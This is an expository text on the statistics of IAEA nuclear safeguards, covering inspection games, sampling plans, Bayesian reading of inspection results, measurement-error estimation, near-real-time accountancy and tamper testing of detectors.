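Suppose a plant keeps plutonium in two stores. Store A has six cans with 8 kg each, and store B has eight cans with 4 kg each. To take 8 kg, the operator has to empty one can in A or two in B. The inspector has time to open only one can, and will notice if it is empty.

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other side's loss. Here the inspector wants the highest possible detection probability and the operator wants the lowest:

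| | Operator empties one can in A | Operator empties two cans in B |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector opens a can in A | 1/6 | 0 |
| Inspector opens a can in B | 0 | 1/4 |

If the inspector always checks store B, where a theft is easier to detect, the operator can steal from A without being detected. If the inspector tosses a coin to choose the store, the detection probability is 12.5% for a theft from B and 8.3% for a theft from A, so the operator still prefers A.

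The inspector does best by choosing A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. The detection probability is 0.6 × 1/6 = 10% for A and 0.4 × 1/4 = 10% for B, so the operator gains nothing by preferring either store. If the operator also chooses A 60% of the time, the inspector has a 10% chance of detection in either store. These strategies form an equilibrium, because neither side can do better by changing only its own.

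Store A holds 48 of the 80 kg, or 60%, and the 8 kg the operator wants is 10% of the total.

The operator can also choose how much to take from each can. If the test reveals shortages of any size, taking 4 kg from each of two cans in A doubles the risk of detection compared with emptying one. Taking less from each can helps the operator only if a coarse test would miss the shortage, so inspectors plan separate samples for different sizes of falsification. The IAEA manual mentions a game in which the operator can choose any number of items and any amount per item. Limited calculations for that game gave basically the same inspection plans.

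### The same game at the fuel plant

In the larger version of the game, the diverter chooses the strategy with the best chance of escaping detection, and the inspector chooses sample sizes that make that chance as small as possible. The IAEA manual applies this minimax solution to the uranium fuel plant.

The plant's strata contain 502,400 kg of uranium, counting receipts, shipments and both inventories. The goal amount of 1,500 kg is about 0.3% of this, so each check has about a 0.3% chance of exposing the diversion. For a 5% chance of missing it, the total number of checks, n, must satisfy:

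(1 − 1,500/502,400)^n = 0.05

The total is about 1,002 checks, which the inspectors divide among the strata in proportion to the uranium in each, as in the two stores. Powder holds 47.8% of the uranium, so it gets 479 checks instead of the 470 given by the ordinary attribute formula. Pellets get 477 instead of 475, and the sample sizes for waste, scrap and sludge do not change.

The results are close because the attribute formula already makes a kilogram equally risky to take from any stratum. The inspector's 60/40 split has the same effect in the two stores.

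The remaining gap of nine containers comes from a shortcut in the game solution, which treats each check as a new draw from the whole stratum. For powder, this gives a sample of about −ln(0.05)/75 = 3.99% of the containers, compared with 3.92% under the attribute formula.

The IAEA manual shows that, once the goal amount and β are fixed, the plan does not depend on the cost of a check either. If pellets were ten times as expensive to check as powder and the inspector checked fewer of them for that reason, the diverter would take more pellets. An inspectorate that cannot afford the plan has to accept a higher β in every stratum.

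### Combining false records with unrecorded losses

An operator can also hide part of a diversion with false records and let the rest appear in MUF. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic analysed this choice for a reprocessing plant near Buffalo, New York, in *Material Accountability and Its Verification* (1975).

In Avenhaus and Nakicenovic's model, the operator wants to take 10 kg of plutonium within six months. To hide part of the loss, the operator can dilute samples of the incoming solution, so that the plant seems to receive less plutonium, or concentrate samples of product and waste, so that more seems to leave. The inspector tests D and MUF separately, with an overall false alarm probability of 5%. They calculate the guaranteed detection probability, which is the probability the inspector can still achieve when the operator divides the 10 kg to make detection least likely.

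The operator's best split shifts MUF and D by roughly the same number of standard deviations. The inspector's best response is to give both tests about the same false alarm probability. At this plant, MUF has a standard deviation of 4.1 kg. If D had the same standard deviation, the simplified formula in the study would give a 69% chance of detecting a 10 kg diversion hidden entirely in MUF, but only about 40% if the operator hid 5 kg in MUF and 5 kg in D.

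Avenhaus and Nakicenovic found that ignoring the correlation between MUF and D made almost no difference at the plant they studied, but the IAEA manual warns that ignoring it can lead to completely wrong conclusions. At the manual's uranium plant, a diverter who hides 1,125 kg through small falsifications and puts 375 kg into MUF escapes both tests 8.2% of the time. Treating the tests as independent would give 13.1%, so in this case the mistake would only make inspectors too cautious.

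The manual also considers a diverter who combines larger falsifications with the other methods. Such a diverter has to escape both the item samples and the MUF − D test. For 1,500 kg at the uranium plant, the chances are:

| Share taken through large and medium falsifications | Escapes the samples | Escapes MUF − D | Escapes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 40% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
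| 70% | 12.3% | 56.6% | 7.0% |
| 90% | 6.7% | 87.5% | 5.9% |
| 100% | 5.0% | 95.0% | 4.8% |

The operator's best strategy is to leave 450 kg as material unaccounted for (MUF) and conceal the rest of the diversion with larger falsifications. With the planned sample sizes, MUF − D has a standard deviation of about 300 kg, so a loss of 450 kg is hard to distinguish from measurement error.

At the mixed-oxide plant, the diverter does best by hiding all 8 kg of plutonium in material unaccounted for (MUF), which succeeds 59% of the time, so checking more items for larger falsifications would not help inspectors. The manual uses a β, or probability of non-detection, of 0.20 for these samples and shows that inspectors could raise it to 0.34 without giving the diverter a better strategy. For the 360 containers of mixed-oxide powder, this would reduce the attribute sample from 27 to 18.

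### When the state can choose to comply

All these games assume that somebody will divert material. But Avenhaus and Canty (1996), in *Attributes Sampling*, consider it equally important to certify that an inspected party has complied. Another chapter of their book, *Inspector Leadership* (1996), questions whether a zero-sum game is a good model. Inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases, and both sides want to avoid false alarms.

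Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, therefore gives the state a payoff for each outcome. It gets 0 if it complies, −b if inspectors detect a violation and d if they miss it. The expected payoff from a violation is −b(1 − β) + dβ. Complying is better if this is negative, which means:

β < b/(b + d)

If the gain from an undetected violation equals the loss from getting caught, a detection probability above 50% deters the state. If the gain is four times the loss, the probability has to be above 80%. A plan with a 95% detection probability fails to deter the state only if the gain is more than 19 times the loss.

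Earlier detection also helps deter violations. In another of Avenhaus's models, an inspection at the end of the year reveals any violation, and the state's gain grows with the time until detection, reaching d after a full year. If the year-end inspection is the only one, the loss from getting caught has to exceed d to deter the state. Adding one interim inspection that makes no errors halves the loss needed. If the interim inspection misses half of all violations but raises no false alarms, the loss needed is two thirds of d.

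False alarms complicate deterrence because they harm both sides. An inspector who was sure that the state would comply would have no reason to inspect, since any alarm would be false. But without inspections, the state could safely violate the agreement. If both sides choose at the same time, the equilibrium therefore includes a small probability of violation. Suppose an inspection has a 95% chance of detecting a violation and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm if the state complies, and the inspector gains ten times as much from a detection as it loses from a false alarm. The state then violates the agreement about 0.5% of the time.

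### Announcing the plan but not the sample

The inspector can remove this remaining incentive by making a commitment. In the leadership game that Avenhaus describes, the inspector always inspects and credibly announces the false alarm probability before the state decides whether to comply. Better detection means more false alarms, so the inspector chooses the lowest false alarm probability at which violating is no better for the state than complying, and in equilibrium the state complies.

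The reprocessing plant whose MUF has a standard deviation of 2.585 kg can serve as an illustration. Suppose the state is considering diverting 8 kg of plutonium into MUF, and a false alarm costs it a tenth as much as getting caught:

| Gain from success compared with loss if caught | Detection probability needed | False alarm probability to announce |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0.1% |
| 4 times | 80% | 1.2% |
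| 9 times | 90% | 3.5% |
| 19 times | 95% | 7.4% |

Both sides have to tolerate more false alarms when diversion is more tempting. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, apply the same principle to inspections over time. They find that, under reasonable assumptions, telling the inspected party the procedures leads it to comply.

The inspector can announce the plan but must keep the random selection secret. In the two-store example, an operator who knows the 60/40 split still faces a 10% risk in either store, but one who knows which store the inspector will visit can steal from the other without risk.

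Ticket checks on Munich's public transport show what can happen when the selection is not secret. In Avenhaus's model, the best probability of checking a passenger is the fare divided by the fine, and in equilibrium the fines cover the cost of the checks. Munich checked passengers at roughly the recommended rate, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half the cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because regular fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors in time to avoid them.

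### Payoffs that nobody can measure

The deterrence condition requires an estimate of the ratio between the value of 8 kg of plutonium to a state and the harm the state would suffer if caught diverting it. Nobody can measure either one exactly, whereas fares and fines are amounts of money.

The game theorists respond by separating the choice of inspection strategy from the question of deterrence. In the foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger's book, Akira Okada explains that if one assumes a violation, the best strategies in the zero-sum game depend only on technical parameters such as detection probabilities. Political parameters matter only to whether inspections will deter a violation. *Inspector Leadership* adds that the wider analysis, which includes compliance, justifies the earlier zero-sum results. In the simple deterrence model, it does so because a lower β makes a violation less attractive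 whatever the values of b and d.

This is a good answer for inspectors who have to divide a fixed number of checks among strata. It does not help them decide whether a detection probability of 50% is enough or 95% is necessary, or which false alarm probability to announce, because those choices depend on the payoffs. Avenhaus distinguishes between the ticket model, which gives concrete advice, and the arms control model, which gives insight into the nature of the problem.

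Officials and political scientists have also objected to the assumption that a state might violate an agreement it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that the assumption is necessary to show that inspections work. Compliance is an equilibrium only if the state could not do better by violating the agreement, and an analyst can show that only by working out what the state would gain or lose from a violation.

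## What a clean sample does and does not establish

Suppose inspectors check 470 containers of powder at the fuel plant and find nothing wrong. If somebody had diverted 1,500 kg, the inspectors would have had a 95% chance of detecting it. This does not mean the operator is 95% likely to be honest, because the chance of a diversion given a clean sample also depends on how likely a diversion was before the inspection.

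### From a clean result to a probability

Bayes' rule combines the prior probability of a violation with the test result. Suppose 100 of 1,000 plants have diverted the goal amount, so the prior probability is 10%. Inspectors test every plant, with a detection probability of 95% and a false alarm probability of 5%. Five of the 100 plants that diverted material pass, as do 855 of the 900 that did not. Five of the 860 clean results therefore come from violators, so a clean result lowers the probability of a violation from 10% to about 0.6%.

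With a detection probability of 20%, 80 diverters pass instead of five. They account for 80 of 935 clean results, or 8.6%, so the inspection has barely changed the original 10%. Other starting points give these results:

| Probability of violation before the test | After a clean result, 20% detection | 50% detection | 90% detection | 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.84% | 0.53% | 0.11% | 0.05% |
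| 10% | 8.6% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 46% | 34% | 9.5% | 5.0% |

Nobody can measure the prior for a real state, and the IAEA does not try. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the agency's technical analysis of how a state could obtain weapons material involves no judgement about whether the state intends to. People who disagree about the prior can still agree on how strong the evidence is, because a clean result divides the odds of a violation by the same factor whatever the prior. That factor is 19 if the detection probability is 95%, but only about 1.2 if it is 20%.

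### What an alarm means

If violations are rare, most alarms are false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 plants have diverted material, and the test detects 95% of diversions but has a 5% false alarm probability. It would raise alarms at 95 of the 100 plants with diversions and at 495 of the 9,900 without, so only 16% of alarms would be correct. Lowering the false alarm probability to 1%, with the same detection probability, would raise this to 49%.

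Avenhaus and Canty point out that attribute sampling assumes no false alarms, because the defects it is meant to find are unmistakable. But an empty container could also result from an innocent listing mistake, so finding one does not prove a violation, even though the assumption, taken literally, implies that it does.

False alarms also accumulate across tests. If inspectors run 100 independent tests on honest operators, each with a 5% false alarm probability, they should expect five false alarms, and the chance of at least one is 99.4%. Even at 1% per test, that chance is 63%. To keep it at 5%, they would have to set the false alarm probability of each test at about 0.05%, which raises the alarm threshold from 1.64 to 3.29 standard deviations. A loss that they would previously have detected 95% of the time would then go undetected half the time.

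Inspectors can instead accept some false alarms and investigate each one. After the alarm that left a 16% chance of diversion, a second independent test of the same quality would raise the chance to 78% if it also gave an alarm, or return it to 1% if it did not. The second test has to use a different instrument or laboratory, because a systematic error that caused the first alarm would probably cause another.

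The IAEA glossary provides for a follow-up sampling plan when the first sample contains a defect. Inspectors can also compare the finding with the plant's records, seals and camera recordings, or wipe surfaces with cloth and analyse any traces of nuclear material. If they cannot find an innocent explanation for a discrepancy, they may conclude that declared material is missing. The glossary also lists a refusal of access as a possible anomaly, so blocking the follow-up could itself count as one.

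### What has to be true for the 95% to hold

The 95% figure for the powder holds only if the list is complete, inspectors choose at random, nobody alters the containers before the measurement, the instrument is independent of the operator, and the diverter takes at least the assumed amount.

If the plant has another 500 containers that are not on the list, the sample still has a 95% chance of exposing a diversion of 1,500 kg from the 12,000 listed containers, but it cannot find the unlisted ones.

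Without random selection, inspectors can draw conclusions only about the containers they checked. Those 470 hold 9,400 kg of uranium, and the inspectors have learned little about the other 230,600 kg. Testing more containers helps only if the additional ones include those the operator was able to keep out of the sample.

An operator who can refill containers after inspectors have chosen them needs little spare powder to hide a large loss. If 75 of the 12,000 containers are empty, a sample of 470 will include about three of them on average, so the operator can hide the loss of 1,500 kg with about 60 kg of spare powder. The IAEA glossary lists similar methods, such as borrowing material from another plant during an inspection or substituting dummy items. If the operator could have used such methods, a clean result shows only that it could produce full containers when inspectors asked for them.

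Seals and cameras can protect the containers until inspectors measure them, and short notice gives an operator less time to borrow material. At some plants, operators regularly send time-stamped declarations of their activities to an electronic mailbox and cannot change them afterwards, so inspectors can arrive at short notice and check the declared figures. By 2014 the IAEA was using short-notice routine inspections at 46 facilities in 13 states.

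What a clean sample establishes depends just as much on the instrument. Suppose inspectors use the plant's own scale, and the operator has set it to show the weight of a full container no matter what is placed on it. A diverter is then as likely to pass as an honest operator, so a 10% prior probability of diversion stays at 10%. The inspectors have confirmed only that the records agree with the scale. They could expose the trick by weighing a reference weight of their own.

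Even an instrument that works properly can miss a defect, so inspectors may achieve a lower detection probability than they planned for. *Stochastic Approaches for Calculating and Aggregating Detection Probabilities for Nuclear Material Diversion* presents a simulation that estimates the achieved probability for each stratum from typical inspection data, including the number of measurements of each kind and their errors. The simulation covers diversions of up to two significant quantities.

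The last condition is the goal amount. If somebody empties enough containers to take 1,500 kg, the sample of 470 misses all of them 5% of the time. The chance of missing them rises to 14% for 1,000 kg, 37% for 500 kg, and 67% for 200 kg. Suppose that before the inspection there was a 5% chance that 200 kg was missing and a 5% chance that 1,500 kg was. Ignoring false alarms, a clean sample reduces the chance that 1,500 kg is missing to 0.3%, but the chance that 200 kg is missing only to 3.6%.

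Dixon (1982), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Evaluation of Nuclear Material Safeguards Activities*, proposed reporting results as a probability distribution for the amount of material missing instead of a yes or no answer. The method needs a response function for each test, which gives the relative probability of every possible result for each amount that might be missing. The distribution shows how much of the uncertainty concerns small losses, but calculating it still requires a prior.

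### Correct declarations and complete ones

A declaration is correct if the material it lists is present in the stated amounts, and complete if it lists everything the state must declare. Sampling items from the declaration tests only whether it is correct.

Suppose the 10% prior consists of a 5% chance that the state has diverted listed material and a 5% chance that it has a secret stock elsewhere. Inspectors test the listed items with a 95% detection probability and a 5% false alarm probability, and the result is clean. The chance of a diversion from the list falls to about 0.3%. The chance of a secret stock rises slightly, to 5.2%, and would not fall even if inspectors measured every listed item perfectly.

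A state can also misuse a declared plant without touching anything on its list. In an example from the IAEA glossary, a state puts undeclared uranium into a safeguarded reactor, irradiates it to produce plutonium and then removes it. Every declared fuel assembly could still be in place when inspectors arrive.

For many years, IAEA inspectors focused mainly on what states had declared, although the agreements also cover undeclared material (IAEA, 2013). The agency's failure to detect Iraq's undeclared programme before the early 1990s exposed the weakness of this practice. The IAEA then developed the Model Additional Protocol, which its Board approved in 1997. States that adopt it must give inspectors access to more places and provide more information, for example on uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and exports of specialized equipment. The IAEA compares the declarations with satellite images,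 trade data and scientific publications, and can analyse environmental samples for traces of undeclared work.

If this work reveals no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, the IAEA can draw its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful activities. This conclusion covers more than a clean sample does, but it has no comparable detection probability because inspectors have no list of hidden buildings to sample from.

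The difference affects how the IAEA can set targets. Arno (2022), in *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities*, infers from the agency's presentations that it would base such targets on how often it carries out particular analyses and, where possible, field visits. The IAEA could meet such a target every year without knowing how likely it was to find a secret plant.

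### Setting detection targets by acquisition route

Since the late 1980s the IAEA has used rules called the Safeguards Criteria to decide how much checking each type of plant needs. They specify detection probabilities of 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection, with higher probabilities for material that a state could use directly in a weapon. For the 12,000 powder containers, a 20% probability requires a sample of only 36, about a tenth of the sample required for 90%. The rules are based on the assumption that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon.

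State-level safeguards take account of each state's capabilities. Analysts look for acquisition paths, sequences of steps leading to one significant quantity of weapons-usable metal. For example, a state might take spent fuel from a declared reactor, secretly reprocess it to extract the plutonium, and secretly convert the plutonium to metal. Bytchkov and Cooley explain in *IAEA Safeguards System* that the IAEA considers a path technically plausible if the state could complete it within five years.

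The IAEA sets an objective for detecting each step and prioritizes some objectives over others. A performance target then states how well inspectors should meet an objective, for example the probability with which they should detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a certain time. According to the IAEA's *Development of a Safeguards approach*, the agency had developed state-level approaches for 133 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements by the end of 2022.

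Lower targets at some declared plants can make sense because a diverter has to avoid detection at every step of the path. If inspectors have a 90% chance of detecting the removal of spent fuel and no chance of detecting the two later steps, the overall detection probability is 90%. It is also about 90% if they have a 50% chance at the reactor and a 55% chance at each later step, assuming the chances are independent. The IAEA also argues that concentrating on objectives avoids unnecessary work, while most of the effort still goes to the most sensitive material. In its 2014 plans, the Safeguards Criteria remained the main basis for inspecting declared plants in states without the broader conclusion, so states that had it offered the most scope for reductions.

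This argument relies on the 55% figure, which nobody can calculate. If the chance of detecting each secret step were 10%, the overall probability would be about 60% instead of 90%. If the IAEA wrongly concludes that a state has no secret reprocessing plant, it may compound the error by reducing its checks on spent fuel that the state could secretly reprocess. A low detection probability also weakens deterrence. In the simple game-theory model, a 20% detection probability deters a state only if the harm from getting caught would be more than four times the gain from success.

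Bytchkov and Cooley question how outsiders could judge lower targets, though they do not oppose lowering them in principle. The results depend on the judgement of the IAEA team responsible for each state, which has to estimate the state's technical abilities and how long it would need to acquire missing ones. The approaches are internal documents that even the state concerned cannot see. When Bytchkov and Cooley wrote, using data up to the end of 2019, nobody had independently assessed how effective the approaches were. They also called for performance targets, without which the IAEA could not evaluate how well an approach was working. By 2022, according to Arno, the IAEA was developing standard guidance for assessing states' abilities and deciding which steps to cover first. Such guidance can make the teams' estimates more consistent, but they can still be wrong about a state's hidden abilities.

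## How well the measurements perform in practice

Every sample size and alarm threshold depends on an estimate of measurement error. The earlier example with 200 cans of plutonium oxide assumed a random error of 5% and a systematic error of 0.5%. *Analysis of the Impact of Safeguards Criteria* (Mullen and Reardon, 1981) used a computer model of plants that make low-enriched uranium fuel and varied seven inputs, including the false alarm probability and both parties' measurement errors. The quality of the inspector's measurements, the goal quantity and the plant's throughput had the greatest effect on the detection probability. Inspectors cannot change the throughput, and the goal quantity follows from the amount needed for a weapon, so their main way to raise the detection probability is to improve their own measurements.

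### What the IAEA expects of a measurement

The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) lists the levels of error that a typical plant laboratory or an inspector in the field should be able to achieve under normal conditions. The values are neither legal limits nor the best results an ideal laboratory could produce. The IAEA keeps a database of more than 30 years of inspectors' measurements, each paired with the value the state declared. IAEA analysts estimate the errors from these pairs, and outside experts review the estimates.

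The target values for plutonium differ widely by method and material:

| Measurement | Random error | Systematic error | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing on an electronic balance, up to 20 kg | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Laboratory titration of plutonium oxide | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.21% |
| Neutron counting, can of plutonium oxide | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Neutron counting, clean mixed-oxide scrap | 5.0% | 2.0% | 5.4% |
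| Neutron counting, waste drum | 10% | 5% | 11.2% |

Titration measures the plutonium in a dissolved sample by a chemical reaction. A neutron counter records the neutrons that plutonium gives off, so inspectors do not have to open a can to measure what is inside. For a can with 2 kg of plutonium, the counter's combined error is about 22 g, compared with about 5 g for weighing the powder, taking a sample and titrating it.

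At these target values, inspectors would do much better than in the earlier example. If the operator uses titration and the inspectors count neutrons from 20 of the 200 cans, D has a standard deviation of about 2.3 kg instead of 4.9 kg, and the chance of detecting the removal of 40 g from every can rises from 50% to about 97%. If the cans held clean scrap, however, the inspectors' systematic error alone would give D a standard deviation of 8 kg. They would have at most a 26% chance of detecting the loss, even if they measured every can.

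Laboratory analysis is of little use for dirty scrap, because a small sample may not represent the whole drum. The target for random sampling error in dirty mixed-oxide scrap is 10%, about 50 times the random error of the titration. Neutron counting has a target of about 5% for this material, but errors can be much larger. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) reports errors of 10% to 50% for heavily contaminated scrap in Japan, where moisture and light elements produced extra neutrons.

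The IAEA's list also lacks values where measurement is hardest. Its table for measuring the total mass of uranium or plutonium by gamma rays has rows for waste drums, scrap drums and uranium stuck inside equipment, but the 2022 edition gives values only for fuel plates and rods of a kind used in research reactors. The listed values may also somewhat understate the errors in everyday work. The IAEA says its analysts removed outliers before estimating the errors for some laboratory methods, so those estimates may not reflect occasional blunders.

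The IAEA used to revise the values about once a decade. It now reviews them continuously and can add new methods when needed, according to *International Target Values* (Krzysztoszek, Berlizov and colleagues, 2024).

### Separating the operator's error from the inspector's

When an operator and an inspector measure the same container, the difference between their results combines both parties' errors. Repeated measurements would help separate these errors, but each party usually measures an item only once. Grubbs' method, named after the statistician Frank Grubbs, instead separates them by using both parties' results from many containers.

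The operator's values vary because the containers hold different amounts and because the operator makes errors. The inspector's values vary for the same two reasons. If the two parties' errors are independent, the only thing that makes their values rise and fall together is the real variation in contents. The covariance of the two sets of values therefore estimates the variance of the contents, and subtracting it leaves the errors:

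operator's error variance = variance of operator's values − covariance

inspector's error variance = variance of inspector's values − covariance

Suppose the contents have a standard deviation of 100 g, the operator's random error is 20 g and the inspector's is 200 g. In a very large set of pairs, the operator's values have a variance of 10,400 g², the inspector's have a variance of 50,000 g², and the covariance is 10,000 g². Subtracting the covariance from each variance gives 400 g² and 40,000 g², the squares of the operator's and inspector's random errors.

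With only four containers, chance can easily outweigh the true covariance in the estimate. In this example, the estimate would be negative nearly a quarter of the time, as if fuller containers tended to give lower readings. The estimate of the operator's error variance would be negative about half the time, which is impossible for a real variance. Burr shows the same problem in real data from three inspections of uranium oxide drums, each covering four drums. In two of the three inspections, the inspector's values tended to fall as the operator's rose.

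More pairs improve the estimate of the inspector's error but barely improve the estimate of the operator's. Even with 50 containers, the estimate of the operator's variance would be negative about 45% of the time, because the inspector's error is so much larger. Burr therefore also uses a modified method that estimates only the combined error of the operator and inspector. This is enough for the D test and the item tests, since both use differences between the two values.

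Systematic error is harder to estimate. In Burr's model, it stays the same throughout an inspection and changes between inspections, so each inspection provides only one new observation of it, however many items the inspectors measure. Even with unlimited items per inspection, an estimate from five inspections could plausibly be anywhere from about a third of the true value to 1.7 times it. An estimate from two inspections could be anywhere from almost zero to more than double the true value.

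### Planning a sample from uncertain errors

Burr simulated how these uncertainties affect an inspection plan for the stratum of 200 items, in which inspectors need to measure 22 for a 95% chance of detecting a shift of 8 kg of plutonium. In the simulation, the operator's measurements have a random error of 1% and a systematic error of 0.1%, and the inspector's errors are five times as large.

The simulated inspectors have to estimate these errors from earlier pairs. Burr repeated the process at least 100,000 times and compared the inspectors' calculated sample size with the correct one. With two pairs from each of two earlier inspections, the calculated size was typically off by 12.9 items (root mean square). With larger sets of pairs, it was off by between 6.3 and 8.0 items.

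An error of 13 items in either direction would mean measuring nine or 35 instead of 22. With nine, the chance of detecting the loss would be about 73%, even if the inspectors set the alarm threshold correctly. With 35, it would be about 99%, but they would measure nearly 60% more items. If inspectors underestimated the standard deviation of D by a third, they would also set the threshold too low, and their false alarm probability would be about 14% instead of 5%.

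The typical error of 6.3 items assumes five inspections with 100 pairs each, a number of pairs Burr considers unrealistic. Ten pairs from each of three to five inspections is usually practical and gives a result almost as good. The extra pairs probably help so little because of the systematic error. If each item holds 1 kg and the inspectors know the random error exactly, the uncertainty from having only five inspections could still lead them to a sample size anywhere between 19 and 35.

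All this assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution. Burr also tested other distributions, since the real one is sometimes uncertain too.

### The problem of scale

Even accurate estimates of error do not help much if the errors are large compared with the amount of material inspectors need to detect. Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and the uncertainty of its balance is 1% of that amount. MUF then has a standard deviation of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If somebody diverted 8 kg, a test with a 5% false alarm probability would raise an alarm only about 6% of the time.

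Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this criticism in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute. As Lyman recounts, Miller considered a plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, the planned size of the Rokkasho plant in Japan. He used the 1% uncertainty that the IAEA then regarded as the international standard for reprocessing, and found that the smallest loss an annual balance could be expected to detect was 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities.

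Miller's figure comes from a formula that the IAEA itself used:

E = 3.29 × δ × A

Here A is the amount of plutonium handled between physical inventories and δ is the relative uncertainty. The factor of 3.29 is twice 1.645, once for the 5% false alarm threshold and once for a 95% chance of detection.

According to Lyman, the IAEA once acknowledged that it could not meet the goal of one significant quantity at such plants, and based a more modest goal on E. It had apparently dropped the more modest goal by 1991. Lyman notes that some people saw the change as a move to stricter standards, but suggests that it could also have been a way to conceal how poor the methods were.

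Measurements have improved since 1990, but not enough to reliably detect a loss of 8 kg of plutonium (one significant quantity) from 8 tonnes. Under the current target values for tank volume, solution density, sampling and laboratory analysis, the measurement of plutonium entering a new plant has a combined systematic error of about 0.3%. On 8 tonnes that is 24 kg, or three significant quantities, before adding any error from measuring product and waste. Detecting an 8 kg loss with 95% probability would require an uncertainty of about 0.03%, and the targets for volume, sampling and analysis are each at least three times that.

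Lyman also argues that inspectorates should accept more false alarms in exchange for better detection, as airports do. This would achieve little at a plant with a standard deviation of 80 kg. Even with a false alarm probability of 20%, inspectors would detect an 8 kg loss only about 23% of the time.

### Closing the balance more often

One response to the problem is near-real-time accountancy, in which the operator closes the balance every few weeks instead of once a year. Less plutonium passes through the plant in a month than in a year, so the monthly error is smaller. At the 8-tonne plant, 1% of a month's throughput is 6.7 kg.

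How much this helps depends on how quickly the diverter works. The table gives the chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg, with a total false alarm probability of 5% for the year. It assumes that all errors are proportional to throughput and that a systematic error lasts the whole year:

| Balance uncertainty | Standard deviation for the year | Loss spread over the year, annual balance | Loss within one month, monthly balances |
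|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 kg | 6% | 12% |
| 0.3% | 24 kg | 9% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 8 kg | 26% | Over 99% |
| 0.03% | 2.4 kg | 95% | Over 99% |

With an uncertainty of 0.3%, monthly balances would make a sudden theft very risky but would leave a slow one almost as hard to detect as before. If staff could renew every calibration each month, systematic errors would partly cancel over the year, and the chance of detecting the slow theft would rise to about 30%. The figures for monthly balances are too favourable because they ignore errors in measuring the plutonium inside the plant at the end of each balance period. Those errors do not shrink when the period is shorter.

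In the mid-1990s the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* that conventional accountancy appeared unable to give high confidence of detecting the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium a year at a plant processing much more than 100 tonnes of spent fuel. It said large plants would have to adopt near-real-time accountancy, which the IAEA had not yet proven on this scale, and even that might not be accurate enough. Lyman doubts that operators always achieve near-real-time accountancy in practice, and cites a British plant whose operator described its system as fully operational but took months to notice a large leak.

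OTA also argues that safeguards are more effective than the precision of the accounts alone suggests, because cameras, seals and checks on the plant's design can rule out some ways of removing material and make others less likely. These measures are especially useful against slow diversion, where the accounts are weakest. But OTA found their contribution very hard to quantify, so it cannot be added to the percentages in the table.

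### Errors that both parties share

When the operator and the inspector make the same error, for example by calibrating their instruments with the same faulty reference material, the error cancels out of D, so D doesn't reveal it. Grubbs' method makes this problem worse by counting some of these shared errors as real variation in the contents.

Sampling at a reprocessing plant can cause such errors. Some plants use a stream of air to lift solution from the input tank to the sampling point, and evaporation on the way makes the sample too concentrated. The IAEA's target for this systematic error is 0.2%, which is 16 kg on 8 tonnes of plutonium. If inspectors analyse part of the operator's sample, their result will contain the same error, however accurate the laboratory is. The plant will seem to have received more plutonium than it did, and its MUF will show a false loss.

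Laboratories usually estimate uncertainty differently, by listing every known source of error and combining them. This can include shared errors the laboratory knows about, but leaves out any source nobody has thought of. Experts heatedly debated the difference between the two approaches when they reviewed the target values in 2010. Burr, Krieger, Norman and others later worked on a joint paper, *Statistical error model based and GUM based analysis*, to reconcile them. According to the IAEA, the paper shows that the approaches are mathematically equivalent and suit different purposes. Comparing their results can also help to find missing sources of error.

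Another weakness of past pairs is that half the data come from the operator. If the operator measures carelessly, the differences will be large, and inspectors who rely only on that plant's history will set a wide alarm threshold. The target values give inspectors an outside standard for recognizing this. Paragraph 55 of INFCIRC/153 also requires the operator's measurement system to meet the latest international standards or be equivalent in quality.

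### Whether the instrument is honest

Inspectors depend less on the operator if they bring their own equipment or send samples elsewhere. The IAEA has a laboratory at Seibersdorf, Austria, and uses a network of others. It can also take a portable system called COMPUCEA to a plant to measure the concentration and enrichment of uranium. Analysts dissolve about 5 g of material, measure how it absorbs X-rays and count its gamma rays. They calibrate the system on site with certified reference material and check it every day. For the uranium content of fuel pellets, the target is a combined error of 0.22%, compared with 0.14% for laboratory titration.

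Inspectors who bring their own equipment still face this problem if someone could have altered it at the plant or in storage. An altered detector might pass a simple test but give false results during an inspection. To look for changes, inspectors can run the detector through a random sequence of settings before it leaves their control and repeat the sequence when it comes back. If the results don't match, someone may have tampered with it. However, inspectors cannot add tests to the original record once the detector has been out of their control, and detectors already in use may have no such record.

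In *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (2026), Li, Vavrek and Peisert tested for tampering by comparing a detector with a reference unit that would stay in the inspector's laboratory. They used three gamma-ray detectors from two manufacturers, at least one dating from 1985 or earlier. They ran each detector through the same random sequence of 100 half-minute measurements, with and without a demonstration form of tampering. The comparison revealed the tampering even when the two detectors came from different manufacturers and differed in how sharply they distinguished energies.

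The method is not yet ready for routine inspections. Even two detectors in good working order give different results, and the size of the difference changes with the settings, so a single alarm threshold may not work. Li and colleagues identified the tampering by looking at graphs and suggest that future versions could detect it automatically. They tested only one form of tampering and warn that differences between field and laboratory conditions could cause false alarms.

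## Unexplained discrepancies at nuclear plants

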